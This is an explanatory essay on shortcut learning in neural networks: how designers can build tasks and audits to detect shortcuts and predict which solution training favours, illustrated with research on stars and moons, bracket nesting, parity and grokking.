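# Designing tasks that neural networks can solve only by learning the intended concept, and checking what they learned

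## What it means to solve a task without learning its concept

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Designers pick a task, gather examples of it and run an automatic procedure, called training, that changes the weights until the network does the task well. Usually they pick the task because they want the network to learn a concept, such as what pneumonia looks like on an X-ray or when the brackets in a formula are properly nested. But training adjusts the weights based only on how well the network scores on the task, and a network can often score well without learning the concept.

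*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) cites the case of a network that detected pneumonia well on scans from a number of hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The network had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan. Because pneumonia was more common in some hospitals than in others, it could predict the diagnosis reasonably well from the hospital. The intended solution, which uses the concept the designers wanted the network to learn, was to judge the lungs. Recognising the hospital was a shortcut, a solution that scores well in training and on similar test data without using the concept, but fails when conditions change.

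The design of the task might prevent this. If no easier solution solves the task, the argument goes, the network has to learn the intended one. How far this holds depends first on what training does.

### How training changes a network

Take a network that sorts images into two classes. It receives the pixel values, combines them through several layers of arithmetic that use the weights, and outputs a probability for each class. A loss function turns that output into one number, which is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability. The usual choice is the negative logarithm of that probability, so that 0.9 on the correct class gives a loss of about 0.1 and 0.1 on the correct class gives a loss of about 2.3. The weights start at random values. At each step the procedure works out how the loss L would change if each weight w changed slightly, and moves the weight a little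 way in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the step size, or learning rate. Training repeats this step many thousands or millions of times on different batches of examples.

Some tasks have no single correct answer to compare the network's output with. In reinforcement learning, the network produces an answer or an action, a verifier (a program or a person) scores it, and training changes the weights to make high-reward outputs more probable. In both cases the score depends only on the outputs, so two networks that give the same outputs on every training example get the same loss, even if they compute those outputs in different ways.

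Other parts of the set-up do favour some solutions over others. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, which favours solutions that work with small weights. The architecture, the fixed layout of the network, makes some computations easy and others impossible. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, each layer has several attention heads, which calculate how much information each position in a sequence of symbols takes from the other positions. The random seed also has an effect because it sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. Geirhos and colleagues group these influences under architecture, training data, loss function and optimisation method. Together they make up the inductive bias, the set of assumptions that influence which solutions a network can learn and how readily.

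### Why an ordinary test cannot tell solutions apart

Designers check a trained network on a test set of examples that they kept out of training. They usually split their data at random, so training and test examples come from the same source in the same proportions. A good test score then shows that the network hasn't merely stored its training examples, but it is much weaker evidence of which solution the network found.

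An input distinguishes a shortcut from the intended solution if the two produce different answers on it. If a fraction δ of the source's inputs are distinguishing, a test of n inputs contains none of them with probability (1 − δ)ⁿ. With one distinguishing input in 10,000 and a test of 1,000 inputs, that probability is about 90%. If δ is zero, even a larger test from the same source cannot separate the shortcut from the intended solution.

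Geirhos and colleagues built a toy task in which δ is zero. They trained a small three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and moons were always in the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the stars and moons moved to other places. It had learned to classify the objects by location and ignored their shape. To use this shortcut, the network had to combine the object's height with its side of the picture, because neither alone predicts the class.

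Nothing in the training pictures favours shape over position. A person looking at them thinks of shape at once, but that expectation comes from the person. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution depends on the observer. They add that for complex problems nobody can usually write that solution down, which is why designers resort to training.

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" sorts the possible decision rules for a task into four levels, each a subset of the one before. The first level contains every rule, including useless ones. If the task is to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, "answer star whenever there is a white pixel" is useless because both have white pixels. The second level contains the rules that classify the training pictures correctly. Some of these rely on accidents of those pictures and fail on new ones (overfitting). The third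 level contains the rules that also pass a test on new pictures from the same source, including shortcuts. The fourth level contains the rules that still work when the pictures change in ways that should not matter, including the intended solution.

At least three rules for telling stars from moons reach the third level: going by shape, going by position, and counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Out-of-distribution tests, which use inputs that differ systematically from the training data, can distinguish these rules, but each test distinguishes only some of them.

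| Rule | Same layout as in training | Objects moved | Sizes randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | correct | correct | correct |
| Position | correct | fails | correct |
| White pixels | correct | correct | fails |

A test has to be designed to rule out a particular shortcut. A tester who had thought only of position would move the objects, see a network that counts pixels pass, and wrongly conclude that it had learned shape. Animal psychologists faced the same problem long before neural networks existed. The horse Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, until the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed in 1907 that it was reacting to small involuntary movements of the person asking. Hans answered 50 of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not.

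When several different solutions fit the training data and the usual test data equally well, the task is underspecified. Alex D'Amour and colleagues at Google described how common this is in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), and one of their illustrations needs no neural network. In a standard model of an epidemic, the number of infected people I changes at the rate

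dI/dt = (β · S/N − 1/D) · I

where β is the transmission rate, D the duration of an infection, and S/N the share of the population still susceptible. Early on almost everyone is susceptible, so the infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early data fix that difference and leave β and D themselves open. To take invented numbers, β = 0.2 per day with D = 10 days and β = 0.35 per day with D = 4 days both give growth of 10% a day. The first pair predicts a peak with about 15% of the population infected at once, the second a peak below 5%. No amount of care in fitting the early curve will choose between them.

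The same thing happens in image recognition. D'Amour's group trained fifty copies of a standard image classifier on the same photographs, changing only the random seed. On the usual test, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On pixelated versions of the pictures, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. All fifty did badly on pixelated pictures, but that is a separate weakness from the variation between them, which was about twenty times wider than on the usual test, where they had seemed interchangeable. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) reports similar variation in medical networks when the images came from a new type of eye camera or when testers looked separately at patients with different skin types. It describes underspecification as a gap between the requirements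 designers have in mind and those their training procedure enforces.

A spread in accuracy need not show which rule each network follows, but it does in a task from *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025). Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. One rule accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The other also requires that, at every point in the string, the closing brackets so far do not outnumber the opening ones. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, and all 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on the usual test. Li and colleagues then tested the networks on 1,000 strings with equal counts but improper nesting (the simplest kind is ")("). The networks fell into groups, with some following the nesting rule and others the counting rule.

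A third, small group of networks judged the distinguishing strings by their first symbol, accepting a string if it began with an opening bracket. They cannot have been using that rule on ordinary strings, because it gets half of the negative examples wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training, and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on the kind of data they were trained on. So a network may not apply the same rule to all inputs.

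### Two claims about what success implies

The hope that a well-designed task will force a network to learn the concept combines two claims, and they need different evidence.

The necessity claim is that if every successful solution the network could reach uses the concept, then a network that succeeds must be using the concept. This follows logically, but the premise is hard to establish because it covers every such solution, including the ones that nobody has thought of.

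School exams rest on a similar premise, that people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get haikus wrong in a predictable way. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) represents an understanding of a concept as a function f that classifies every relevant example as valid or invalid, with f* as the correct one. It defines a keystone set as a smallest set of questions such that any human understanding that agrees with f* on all of them is f*. A person who answers them all correctly therefore understands the concept. The same inference holds for language models if they have no misunderstandings that people lack. A model with a misunderstanding that no person would have can answer every keystone question correctly and still have the concept wrong.

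The best-known form of the necessity claim concerns language models, which learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token well means understanding the underlying reality that led to it. Perfect prediction of every possible text might require understanding, but real models achieve imperfect scores on a finite collection of texts, and the argument does not establish what score would rule out every shortcut.

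Another rival is a look-up table, a list of inputs with their outputs. Yetman (2025) points out in *Representation in large language models* that such a table can reproduce any finite function, so logic alone can never rule it out. A table of products from 1 × 1 to 12 × 12 passes every test within that range but has no entry for 13 × 12. For any finite task, then, R lies inside C only if something prevents the network from using a table like this, such as a limit on the network's size or a requirement to give answers that the training data did not contain.

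Designers can sometimes remove a known shortcut by choosing an architecture that cannot use it. Geirhos and colleagues note that the design of a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the picture, would have prevented it from learning the position of the stars and moons. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a version of this experiment in which a planted signal agrees with the answer throughout training and then stops agreeing. In one case the signal is an intermediate value that the model can copy; in another it is whether the final answer falls at an even or an odd position in the written working. Models that write out all their working as one long text often kept following the signal after it had stopped being right. Recursive models, which work on one part of the problem at a time and had no access to the signal, were much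 more stable. This is expected, since the experimenters had hidden the signal from them. The result confirms that a shortcut does no harm if the model cannot access it, but it does not show how many unplanted shortcuts the model can still use.

According to the preference claim, training picks whichever workable solution it favours most. One can measure how strongly training disfavours a solution by, for instance, the time it takes to learn, the size of the weights it needs or the length of its description. If the claim is true, R may contain any number of shortcuts, as long as the solution that training favours most lies in C. For example, a network trained on a million different products could solve the task by storing a table with a million entries. If training favours a multiplication procedure over the table, it will find the procedure, even though the table would also work. This condition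 is much easier to meet than necessity, but it requires the designer to know something about which solutions training favours.

Geirhos and colleagues make the strongest version of the preference claim, that networks always learn the easiest possible solution. Yet in *Shortcuts*, a popular version of the same argument in The Gradient, three of them write that there is no reason to expect the network to prefer either position or shape for the stars and moons, since both are valid solutions. These statements are compatible only if the second is about the data, which fit both solutions equally well, and the first is about the rest of the training set-up. Even then, "easiest" has to mean something other than "whatever the network learned", or the claim is true by definition and predicts nothing. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the work of determining which solutions are easy is unfinished.

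The bracket experiment suggests that training does not always find the simplest rule, at least if simplicity is a property of the rule alone. Networks with one layer never learned nesting. Networks with two or three layers learned either counting or nesting, depending on the training settings and the random seed. Weight decay made counting more common in networks with one or three layers but nesting more common in those with two, although one might expect it to favour the simpler rule in all of them. Either a rule's simplicity depends on the architecture and starting weights, or training only tends towards the simplest solution. In both cases, a designer needs a margin of safety, and one successful run is weak evidence about the next.

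### Three meanings of having learned a concept

Both claims are about a network that "uses the concept", and people who say a network has learned a concept can mean at least three things.

People who say a network has learned a concept may mean that it gives right answers on new inputs. This shows little unless the new inputs include some for which the concept and other rules the network might have learned give different answers. This meaning matters to someone who only needs the answers and knows roughly what inputs to expect.

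They may mean that some internal variable tracks the concept, so that an observer who read the network's internal activity could tell, say, whether a string was properly nested. Yetman makes this exact with mutual information. For an internal state X and a feature Y of the input,

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is what remains of it once Y is known. If the result is above zero, the state carries information about the feature. That is a low bar, because almost everything correlates with something. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink in stock at the factory that printed it, and nobody would say that this is what the map represents.

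Or they may mean that the network uses such a variable to produce its answers. Yetman requires the state to play a causal role in behaviour related to the feature, and this behaviour to survive small changes in the surrounding conditions. The philosopher Harding had proposed similar criteria for information and use in 2023, and also required that the state could in principle misrepresent the feature. In practice, researchers look for the information with a probe, a small separate model that reads a quantity from the network's activity. They test for use with an intervention, a deliberate change to that activity.

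Real networks can meet one of these meanings without meeting another. Li and colleagues found attention heads that reliably marked the positions where a string broke the nesting rule, and networks with such heads usually followed that rule on the distinguishing strings. But when the researchers disabled the heads, they found that some kinds had been pushing the network away from the nesting rule. The variable tracked the concept and helped to predict the network's behaviour without producing it. A network can also use a concept and still give wrong answers. In Yetman's example, a traveller uses a map at every turn but always gets lost, because they consistently line up its compass rose the wrong way round.

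Even correct answers on every possible input don't show how a network produces them. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared two networks that take a pixel's coordinates and output its colour. Both draw the same picture of a skull, and since the pixels are the only possible inputs, no test of the networks' outputs could tell them apart. One came from Picbreeder, an open-ended search in which no one had set the skull as a target. The other came from ordinary training on the finished picture. Kumar and colleagues displayed what every unit in each network computed and found large differences. The first network was close to having one mechanism for each regularity in the picture, whereas the second had split the same regularities into disconnected pieces and tangled them together. When they varied single weights, the resulting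 variations on the skull were far more sensible in the first network than in the second. That large language models have the same defect is still a conjecture, and they are very different from a network that draws one picture.

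## Finding the cheaper solutions and predicting which one the network will prefer

Before training, a designer can write the concept as a rule that gives an answer for every input, list other rules that would score nearly as well on the training data, and estimate which of them this particular network would learn most easily. In natural language inference, for example, a network reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The intended rule compares what the sentences mean. Another rule uses the number of words they share, and a third uses single words in the second sentence that happen to appear with one of the answers.

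A list of rival solutions contains only those the designer can think of. Two kinds of audit can reveal others, because they test only whether the task is easier than it should be.

### Two audits that reveal cheap solutions

A partial-input audit trains a model on inputs that lack something the intended solution needs. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan and colleagues hid the first sentence of each language inference example from a simple text classifier. It still chose the right answer for about 67% of the examples in the SNLI dataset and 53% in MultiNLI, while guessing would get about a third right. Crowd workers had written the second sentences, and they often produced a contradiction by adding a word like "nobody" or "never".

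Questions about pictures have the same weakness. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), Scimeca, Oh and colleagues mention the question of what colour the banana in the image is, which a model can usually answer without the image. Brown and colleagues made the audit stricter in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set" to Expose Exploitable Non-Visual Shortcuts* (2025). They trained a language model on the text of a benchmark's test questions, without the pictures or videos, and scored it on questions they had held back. This identifies questions that a model can answer from patterns peculiar to the benchmark, as well as from general knowledge such as the usual colour of bananas. They found such patterns in all four benchmarks they examined.

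A high score on partial input proves that a shortcut exists for many of the examples, but not that a network given the whole input will use it. A low score doesn't rule out shortcuts, since some need every part of the input. For example, counting the words that two sentences share requires both sentences, so a test that hides either one can't detect that shortcut.

The other audit keeps the whole input and shrinks the network. Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, start from the assumption that a problem which took evolution millions of years, and has puzzled engineers for decades, is unlikely to have a trivial solution. If a network that is too small to learn the concept scores well anyway, the data probably contain a shortcut. They tried this on handwritten digits whose colour went with the digit, and on photographs of 200 kinds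 of object to which they had given a different visual style for each kind. The accuracies were:

| Images and network | Trained and tested without the cue | Trained and tested with the cue | Trained with the cue, tested without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small | 0.908 | 0.970 | 0.617 |
| Digits, large | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.384 |
| Photographs, small | 0.085 | 0.701 | 0.007 |
| Photographs, large | 0.414 | 0.880 | 0.005 |

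The shortcut is easy to detect in the photographs. The small network can hardly do the task without the styles but gets 70% right with them, and the large network trained on the same data falls to chance once the styles are removed. The shortcut is harder to detect in the digits, because even the small network recognises plain digits fairly well. The only sign is that the gap between the two networks shrinks from 0.088 to 0.029. Extra capacity did not protect against the shortcut either, since the large network did worse than the small one without the colours.

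A small network can also show which examples carry the shortcut. Dagaev and colleagues added a line of three coloured pixels to 30% of the training images in a two-class task, red for one class and blue for the other. They then gave each image the weight

w = 1 − p(correct class)

where p is the probability that the small network assigns. Images that the small network finds easy get a weight near zero. From these weights alone, a simple classifier could tell images with the line from those without it 91.5% of the time. When the weights came from a large network, the figure was 70.0%, which is what one gets by answering "no line" every time. The large network had mastered nearly everything, so its confidence said nothing about how it had done so. (The same weights can reduce the influence of the suspect images in later training.)

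It is hard to choose the size of the small network, and Dagaev and colleagues concede that no simple procedure guarantees a suitable one. A network with too much capacity learns part of the intended concept, so its success can be mistaken for evidence of a shortcut, as may have happened with easy pairs such as frogs and ships. If the network has too little capacity, it will miss any shortcut that takes some computation. Designers also rarely have a version of the data without the cue, so they have to judge how well a small network should do. This is easy to judge when a one-layer network appears to read medical scans, but much harder for most other tasks.

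### Which of several cues a network uses

Knowing that a shortcut exists is not enough to predict whether a network will learn it, because several others may be available. Scimeca and colleagues tested which cues networks prefer when all are equally reliable. Their pictures showed simple objects that varied in colour, shape, size and orientation. In the training set, all four properties varied together, so a network could classify every picture correctly from any one of them. The test pictures included the other combinations. For example, if small size, triangular shape and blue colour each went with a different class in training, the class the network assigns to a small blue triangle shows which cue it follows.

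For each cue, they measured how often the network gave the answer that cue implies, across all combinations. With three classes, a network that follows one cue perfectly scores 100% for that cue and 33.3% for each of the others. They trained three quite different architectures ten times each, and colour scored near 100% in all of them. In two of the three, the other cues scored 33.3%. The third, a convolutional network called ResNet-20, also slightly followed size, shape and orientation, in that order. When they left colour out, size became the preferred cue.

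They repeated the experiment with photographs of faces, where ethnicity, gender and age predicted the class equally well. Networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. But none of the three explained the networks' perfect accuracy on the combinations they had trained on, which suggests that they also used a cue that nobody had labelled, even though the dataset was built for this comparison.

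Why colour? Scimeca and colleagues explain the order by description length. The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) of a function f is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Earlier theoretical work had found that if one picks a network's weights at random, the probability of getting the function f is at most roughly

P(f) ≈ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

with constants a and b that do not depend on f. Simple functions therefore take up far more of the space of possible weights than complex ones, and training is more likely to end in one of them. Nobody can compute K exactly, so the experimenters estimated it by training ResNet-20s of different widths on one cue at a time and recording the smallest that could fit its labels with under 1% error. Colour needed 1,200 weights, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. For orientation even 273,000 were not enough. This is the same order in which ResNet-20 had favoured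 the cues.

Another of their measurements only partly agrees with the ranking by network size. They took networks that already followed one cue, changed the weights by a random amount and resumed training on the ambiguous data. Networks that had followed colour returned to it even after large changes, while the others drifted towards colour. But networks that followed shape withstood larger changes than those that followed size, which reverses the order of those two cues in the ranking by network size. A designer can trust such measurements to separate colour from orientation, but should be more careful when two cues are similarly easy to learn.

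### When the less reliable cue wins

In real data, one cue is usually more reliable than another. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) tested whether networks use the more reliable cue by varying predictivity and availability separately. Predictivity is how often a feature indicates the correct class, and availability is how easily the network can extract it from the input.

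Each of their examples began with two numbers, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core feature, the one they wanted the network to use. The sign of each number matched the class with a probability they chose. They then built a 100-dimensional input

x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c

where w_s and w_c are fixed random directions. Raising α_s makes the shortcut a larger part of the input but no more reliable. Since the best possible classifier would also make some use of both features, they measured shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus that of the best classifier, on a scale from −1 to 1.

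Networks over-relied on the shortcut when its amplification α_s was 64 times that of the core feature, even though the shortcut was right 85% of the time and the core feature 90%. This bias grew with the number of layers. It was small in networks with purely linear units, but a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, was enough to produce it.

Hermann and colleagues also derived a rule for very wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product αμ, where α is the feature's amplification and μ is the distance of its average from zero in each class. The more predictive the feature, the larger μ is. A predictivity of 0.9 corresponds to μ ≈ 1.28 and one of 0.85 to μ ≈ 1.04, so by this rule the network is more sensitive to the less predictive feature once that feature's amplification is about 1.24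 times the other's. The derivation uses several approximations and gives only the direction of the bias. The effect at 1.24 could be far too small to notice, so the figure isn't a practical threshold, but it does show that the shortcut's lead in availability doesn't have to be enormous.

In images, a feature's availability can depend on something as simple as size. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. An ordinary image classifier over-relied on the circle when it was larger, even if the square was more reliable. They found the same effect in photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. Enlarging the bird, deleting patches of the background or removing the background's colour each made the network better at recognising birds in the wrong surroundings. A designer can measure these properties in the images without training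 a network.

### Availability as speed of learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* had left open what makes a solution easy. A more recent theory ties it to the speed of learning. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, work with the neural tangent kernel, a table with an entry for every pair of training examples. Each entry measures how much a small training step on one example changes the network's output on the other. The table's eigenvectors are patterns of answers across the training set, and in a very wide network training learns each pattern independently. After time t, the share of pattern i still to learn is

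e^(−ηλᵢt)

where η is the learning rate and λᵢ the pattern's eigenvalue. Suppose that one pattern has an eigenvalue ten times that of another. By the time the network has learned 99% of the fast pattern, it has learned only 37% of the slow one.

Lim and colleagues proved for linear networks that patterns belonging to larger groups of examples have larger eigenvalues. If 95% of waterbirds appear over water, the birds over water form a large group, and the network first learns what sets that group apart.

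This explains a head start. It does not yet explain why the network fails to catch up once it has had time to learn everything, and here their second result is the more useful one. When the groups' averages point in perpendicular directions, the weight that a fully trained linear network puts on a group's direction has the size

πm / (v + πm²)

where π is the group's share of the data, m the length of its average and v the average variance within groups. Take two groups with shares of 90% and 10%, and let m be 1 for both. If v is 0.01, the weights are 0.99 and 0.91, so the small group counts for nearly as much as the large one. If v is 0.5, they are 0.64 and 0.17. The imbalance survives training because examples within a group differ from one another, as they do in any real dataset.

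This seems to contradict the finding that linear networks are hardly biased. Lim and colleagues object that the earlier proof assumed very small variances. The two results also measure bias differently. Hermann's group counted only reliance beyond that of the best classifier, whereas the weights in the formula are the best linear fit to the training data, as measured by squared error. A linear network that relies on the majority's background may therefore be the best fit to an unbalanced dataset. Either kind of reliance is a failure for the designer, but if the best fit also relies on the background, only changing the data will fix it.

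### The same cue can be cheap for one learner and costly for another

Everything so far concerns ordinary networks with ordinary training, and changing either can change how easily the network learns each solution. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) study the effect of the number of examples in each training step. They model each example as a player that can push the network towards the core feature or the shortcut, with the fall in its own loss as the payoff. Strategies with higher payoffs spread, and players occasionally switch at random. In this model, every player ends up on the shortcut when each step uses the whole training set, and on the core feature when each step uses a small random batch.

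The model assumes that separate parts of the network handle the two features, and the evidence for its conclusion is weak. On coloured digits, training in batches of 128 gave 98.06% accuracy, compared with 97.10% for training on the whole set at once, but the test images came from the same source as the training data, so the colours still helped. Small batches also do not solve the problem. The large network of Dagaev and colleagues was trained in batches of 256, and its score still fell to 0.384 without the colours. A simpler measurement by Li, Gai and Zhang may be more useful to a designer. In their training images, colour accounted for 25.43% of the variation between pixel values, and the class of digit accounted for 16.61%. According to their theory, networks first learn whatever accounts for the most variation, and the networks did learn colour first.

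The activation function, the curve that each unit applies to its input, also affects which solution a network prefers. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues used an outer training loop to choose the activation function that gave the best results on new data. For classifying images, the loop arrived at curves very like the ReLU and its common variants. For predicting numerical values and for data in tables, it found irregular curves that favour more complex functions, and these did better. On tasks with known shortcuts, different curves led the network to use different features of the image. A ranking of solutions by how readily a network learns them therefore applies only to that kind of network, and a designer who changes the network has to measure again.

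A network that favours a shortcut may still have the features for the intended solution. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) divided image networks into six blocks of layers and trained some blocks on clean data and the rest on data with a planted cue. One cue was a faint digit in the corner that indicated the class. A strong version of this cue raised a ResNet-18's error on clean pictures from 4.3% to 25.3%. When only the last block learned from clean data, about three quarters of that increase disappeared. Across three datasets and four architectures, this share ranged from 67% to 88%.

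The blocks before the last had mostly learned the cue without losing the features that the intended solution needs. The networks may have learned those features earlier, when they trained on a large collection of photographs. Tsoy and Konstantinov also found that no single block accounted for the shortcut, and that the blocks that learned it differed between datasets and architectures, so a designer cannot count on finding it in a known place.

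### A worked example: the parity of a string of bits

For some tasks, we can work out on paper what a given network can do easily. For example, the parity of a string of bits is 1 if it contains an odd number of ones and 0 if it contains an even number. The obvious method reads the string from left to right, keeping one bit of memory and flipping it at every 1. Another method counts all the ones, then looks up whether the total is odd.

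| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Memory bit (first method) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ones so far (second method) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Both methods give 0 for the whole string, but a transformer needs far more layers for the first than for the second. It processes all positions at once and passes information from layer to layer, so flipping one bit at a time through a string of 100 takes about 100 layers. A single attention head can add up the bits in one step by spreading its attention evenly over the string, and the rest of the same layer can then turn the total into odd or even. A transformer with 16 layers has too few for the first method in its plain form, so one can predict before training that it will learn something else.

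*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proves that a transformer can imitate any automaton with a number of layers that grows only as the logarithm of the string's length. An automaton is a machine that updates a state from a fixed set with each symbol it reads. A parity counter, for example, has two states. The transformer combines the updates themselves instead of tracking the states. Each symbol stands for an operation such as "flip" or "keep". One layer merges neighbouring operations into pairs, the next merges the pairs into fours, and seven layers cover a string of 100 symbols. For a large class of automata, including parity counters, a fixed number of layers is enough for any length.

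They call all such solutions shortcuts, although an exact one is right on every string and so would not fail when conditions change. The problem is with the solutions that training finds. They trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on strings of 100 symbols from 19 automata. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs reached over 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. The networks had seen at most a million of at least 2¹⁰⁰ possible strings, so they cannot have memorised the answers.

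For parity, though, accuracy fell as the share of ones moved away from the 50% used in training, and it dropped sharply on longer strings. The counting method explains this, because a network that counts has to learn separately which totals are odd. In a random string of 100 bits, the number of ones lies between 30 and 70 in all but about 3 cases in 100,000, so the network sees almost no full-length strings outside that range in training. Liu and colleagues checked accuracy against the number of ones and found that the network failed on unfamiliar counts. The one-bit memory avoids this problem because its only values are 0 and 1, and both appear in every batch.

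Recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and carry a state forward, kept perfect accuracy in these tests. So did transformers that wrote out each intermediate state and attended mainly to recent positions. Writing out the states gives a transformer one step per symbol, so it can use the flip-as-you-go method. In both cases, the experimenters changed which solution was easiest for the network without changing the concept.

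### Does "cheapest" just mean "whatever the network learned"?

The claim that networks learn the easiest solution is circular unless designers measure how easy each solution is without looking at which one the network learns.

Sometimes this is possible before any training. The number of layers that a method for parity needs follows from the architecture, and Hermann and colleagues set each feature's amplification when they generated the data. In other cases a separate experiment can make it possible. The figure of 1,200 weights for colour comes from networks trained on colour labels alone, with no competing cue, so it could have been larger than the figure for shape. Networks' preference for colour would then have counted against the explanation.

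One of Lim and colleagues' experiments came closer to being circular. They defined availability as how well a set of labels lines up with the kernel's fastest-learned patterns, and found that shortcut labels in photographs of birds and faces had higher availability than the true labels. But they had chosen the shortcut labels by looking at the trained network's predictions on the test set. The result is consistent with the theory, but a designer could not have used this method to identify the shortcut before training the network. Their test with a patch in the corner of handwritten digits is better evidence for this purpose because they chose the cue in advance. When they enlarged the patch from one pixel to seven by seven, its availability rose.

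A designer can copy this procedure by choosing a measure of difficulty, training the same kind of network on each listed rule separately, and recording which rule the network is predicted to prefer before training it on the real task. The designer then tests the trained network on inputs for which the rules give different outputs. A wrong prediction suggests that the measure is poor or that the list is missing a competing rule.

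The difficulty of learning the intended solution is the hardest to measure, because the measurement requires examples on which no other solution works. A designer who had plenty of those would simply train on them. In the experiment with coloured shapes, the labels took no effort to produce, but even the largest network failed to fit the orientation labels, so the experiment gives only a lower bound on how hard that cue is to learn. For a task like judging lungs on an X-ray, the designer may be able to measure only the shortcuts. If one of them is very easy to learn, that is reason enough to expect the network to learn it instead, but if none of the listed shortcuts is easy, that doesn't show that the network will learn the intended solution.

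## How much data or variety makes the intended solution the cheapest

A network can also get its training examples right by storing the answer to each one. Unlike the shortcuts described so far, this solution takes up more of the network's capacity as the data grow. The table of products mentioned earlier gets longer with every product, but a multiplication procedure does not, so with enough examples the procedure should need less capacity than the table. The same reasoning applies to variety, since storing ten thousand tasks takes more capacity than storing ten. In small experiments, researchers can measure how many examples or tasks it takes before the general solution needs less capacity than storing the answers.

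### Why memorising costs more as the data grow

In 2021, Power and colleagues trained networks on small tasks such as modular arithmetic, in which one keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. The networks soon got every training example right but did badly on the test. Long after that, with continued training, they seemed to change their solution, and test accuracy eventually rose to 100%. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

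Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain it as a switch from an expensive solution to a cheaper one, where the cost is the size of the weights. Their argument starts from a network that already gets every training example right. For each possible answer the network calculates a score, called a logit, and it converts these scores into probabilities. Suppose that there are 113 possible answers, and that the correct one has a logit of 5 and the others 0. The correct answer then gets a probability of 57%. Doubling its logit to 10 raises this to 99.5% and lowers the loss from 0.56 to 0.005. Training therefore keeps pushing the logits up after all the answers are right, which usually takes larger weights. Weight decay pushes the other way, because it acts as a penalty on large weights:

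total loss = loss on the data + (λ/2) · P²

Here P² is the sum of the squared weights (P is called the parameter norm), and λ is the strength of weight decay.

In this argument, a circuit is any mechanism inside the network that turns inputs into logits. One circuit is more efficient than another if it produces the same logits with a smaller norm. When a network contains a circuit that memorises and a more efficient one that generalises, training can lower the total loss by strengthening the efficient circuit and weakening the other. The network answers the training examples correctly throughout, so only its test accuracy changes.

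Varma and colleagues conclude that three conditions are enough for grokking: the network can form both a memorising and a generalising circuit, the generalising circuit is more efficient, and it takes longer to learn. They tested this in a simulation where two fixed look-up tables stood in for the circuits and training could adjust the strength of each. When all three conditions held, the test loss fell late. The test loss never fell when they made the generalising table less efficient, and it fell immediately when training could strengthen both tables equally fast.

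The number of training examples affects each circuit's efficiency differently. When the designer adds an example, the generalising circuit already predicts it correctly and needs no more weight, but a memorising circuit almost always gets it wrong and has to use more weight to store it. Memorising probably takes less weight for a handful of examples, but at some dataset size the two circuits need the same amount. Varma and colleagues call this the critical dataset size.

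Suppose, with invented numbers, that for logits of a given size the memorising circuit needs a squared norm of 0.1 per example and the generalising circuit needs 150 in total. The two squared norms are then equal at a critical size of 1,500 examples. Weight decay multiplies both by the same coefficient, λ, so changing λ cannot change which is smaller. The theory therefore predicts that the critical size does not depend on the strength of weight decay, as long as there is some.

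### Testing the critical dataset size

Varma and colleagues tested these predictions on addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 possible input pairs and which small transformers solve with a trigonometric method. To isolate memorisation, they trained networks on random answers, which follow no rule. The parameter norm these networks needed to produce logits of a given size rose with the number of examples, while in networks that had learned the trigonometric method it stayed the same. Both norms varied a good deal with the random seed, so the critical dataset size differs between runs.

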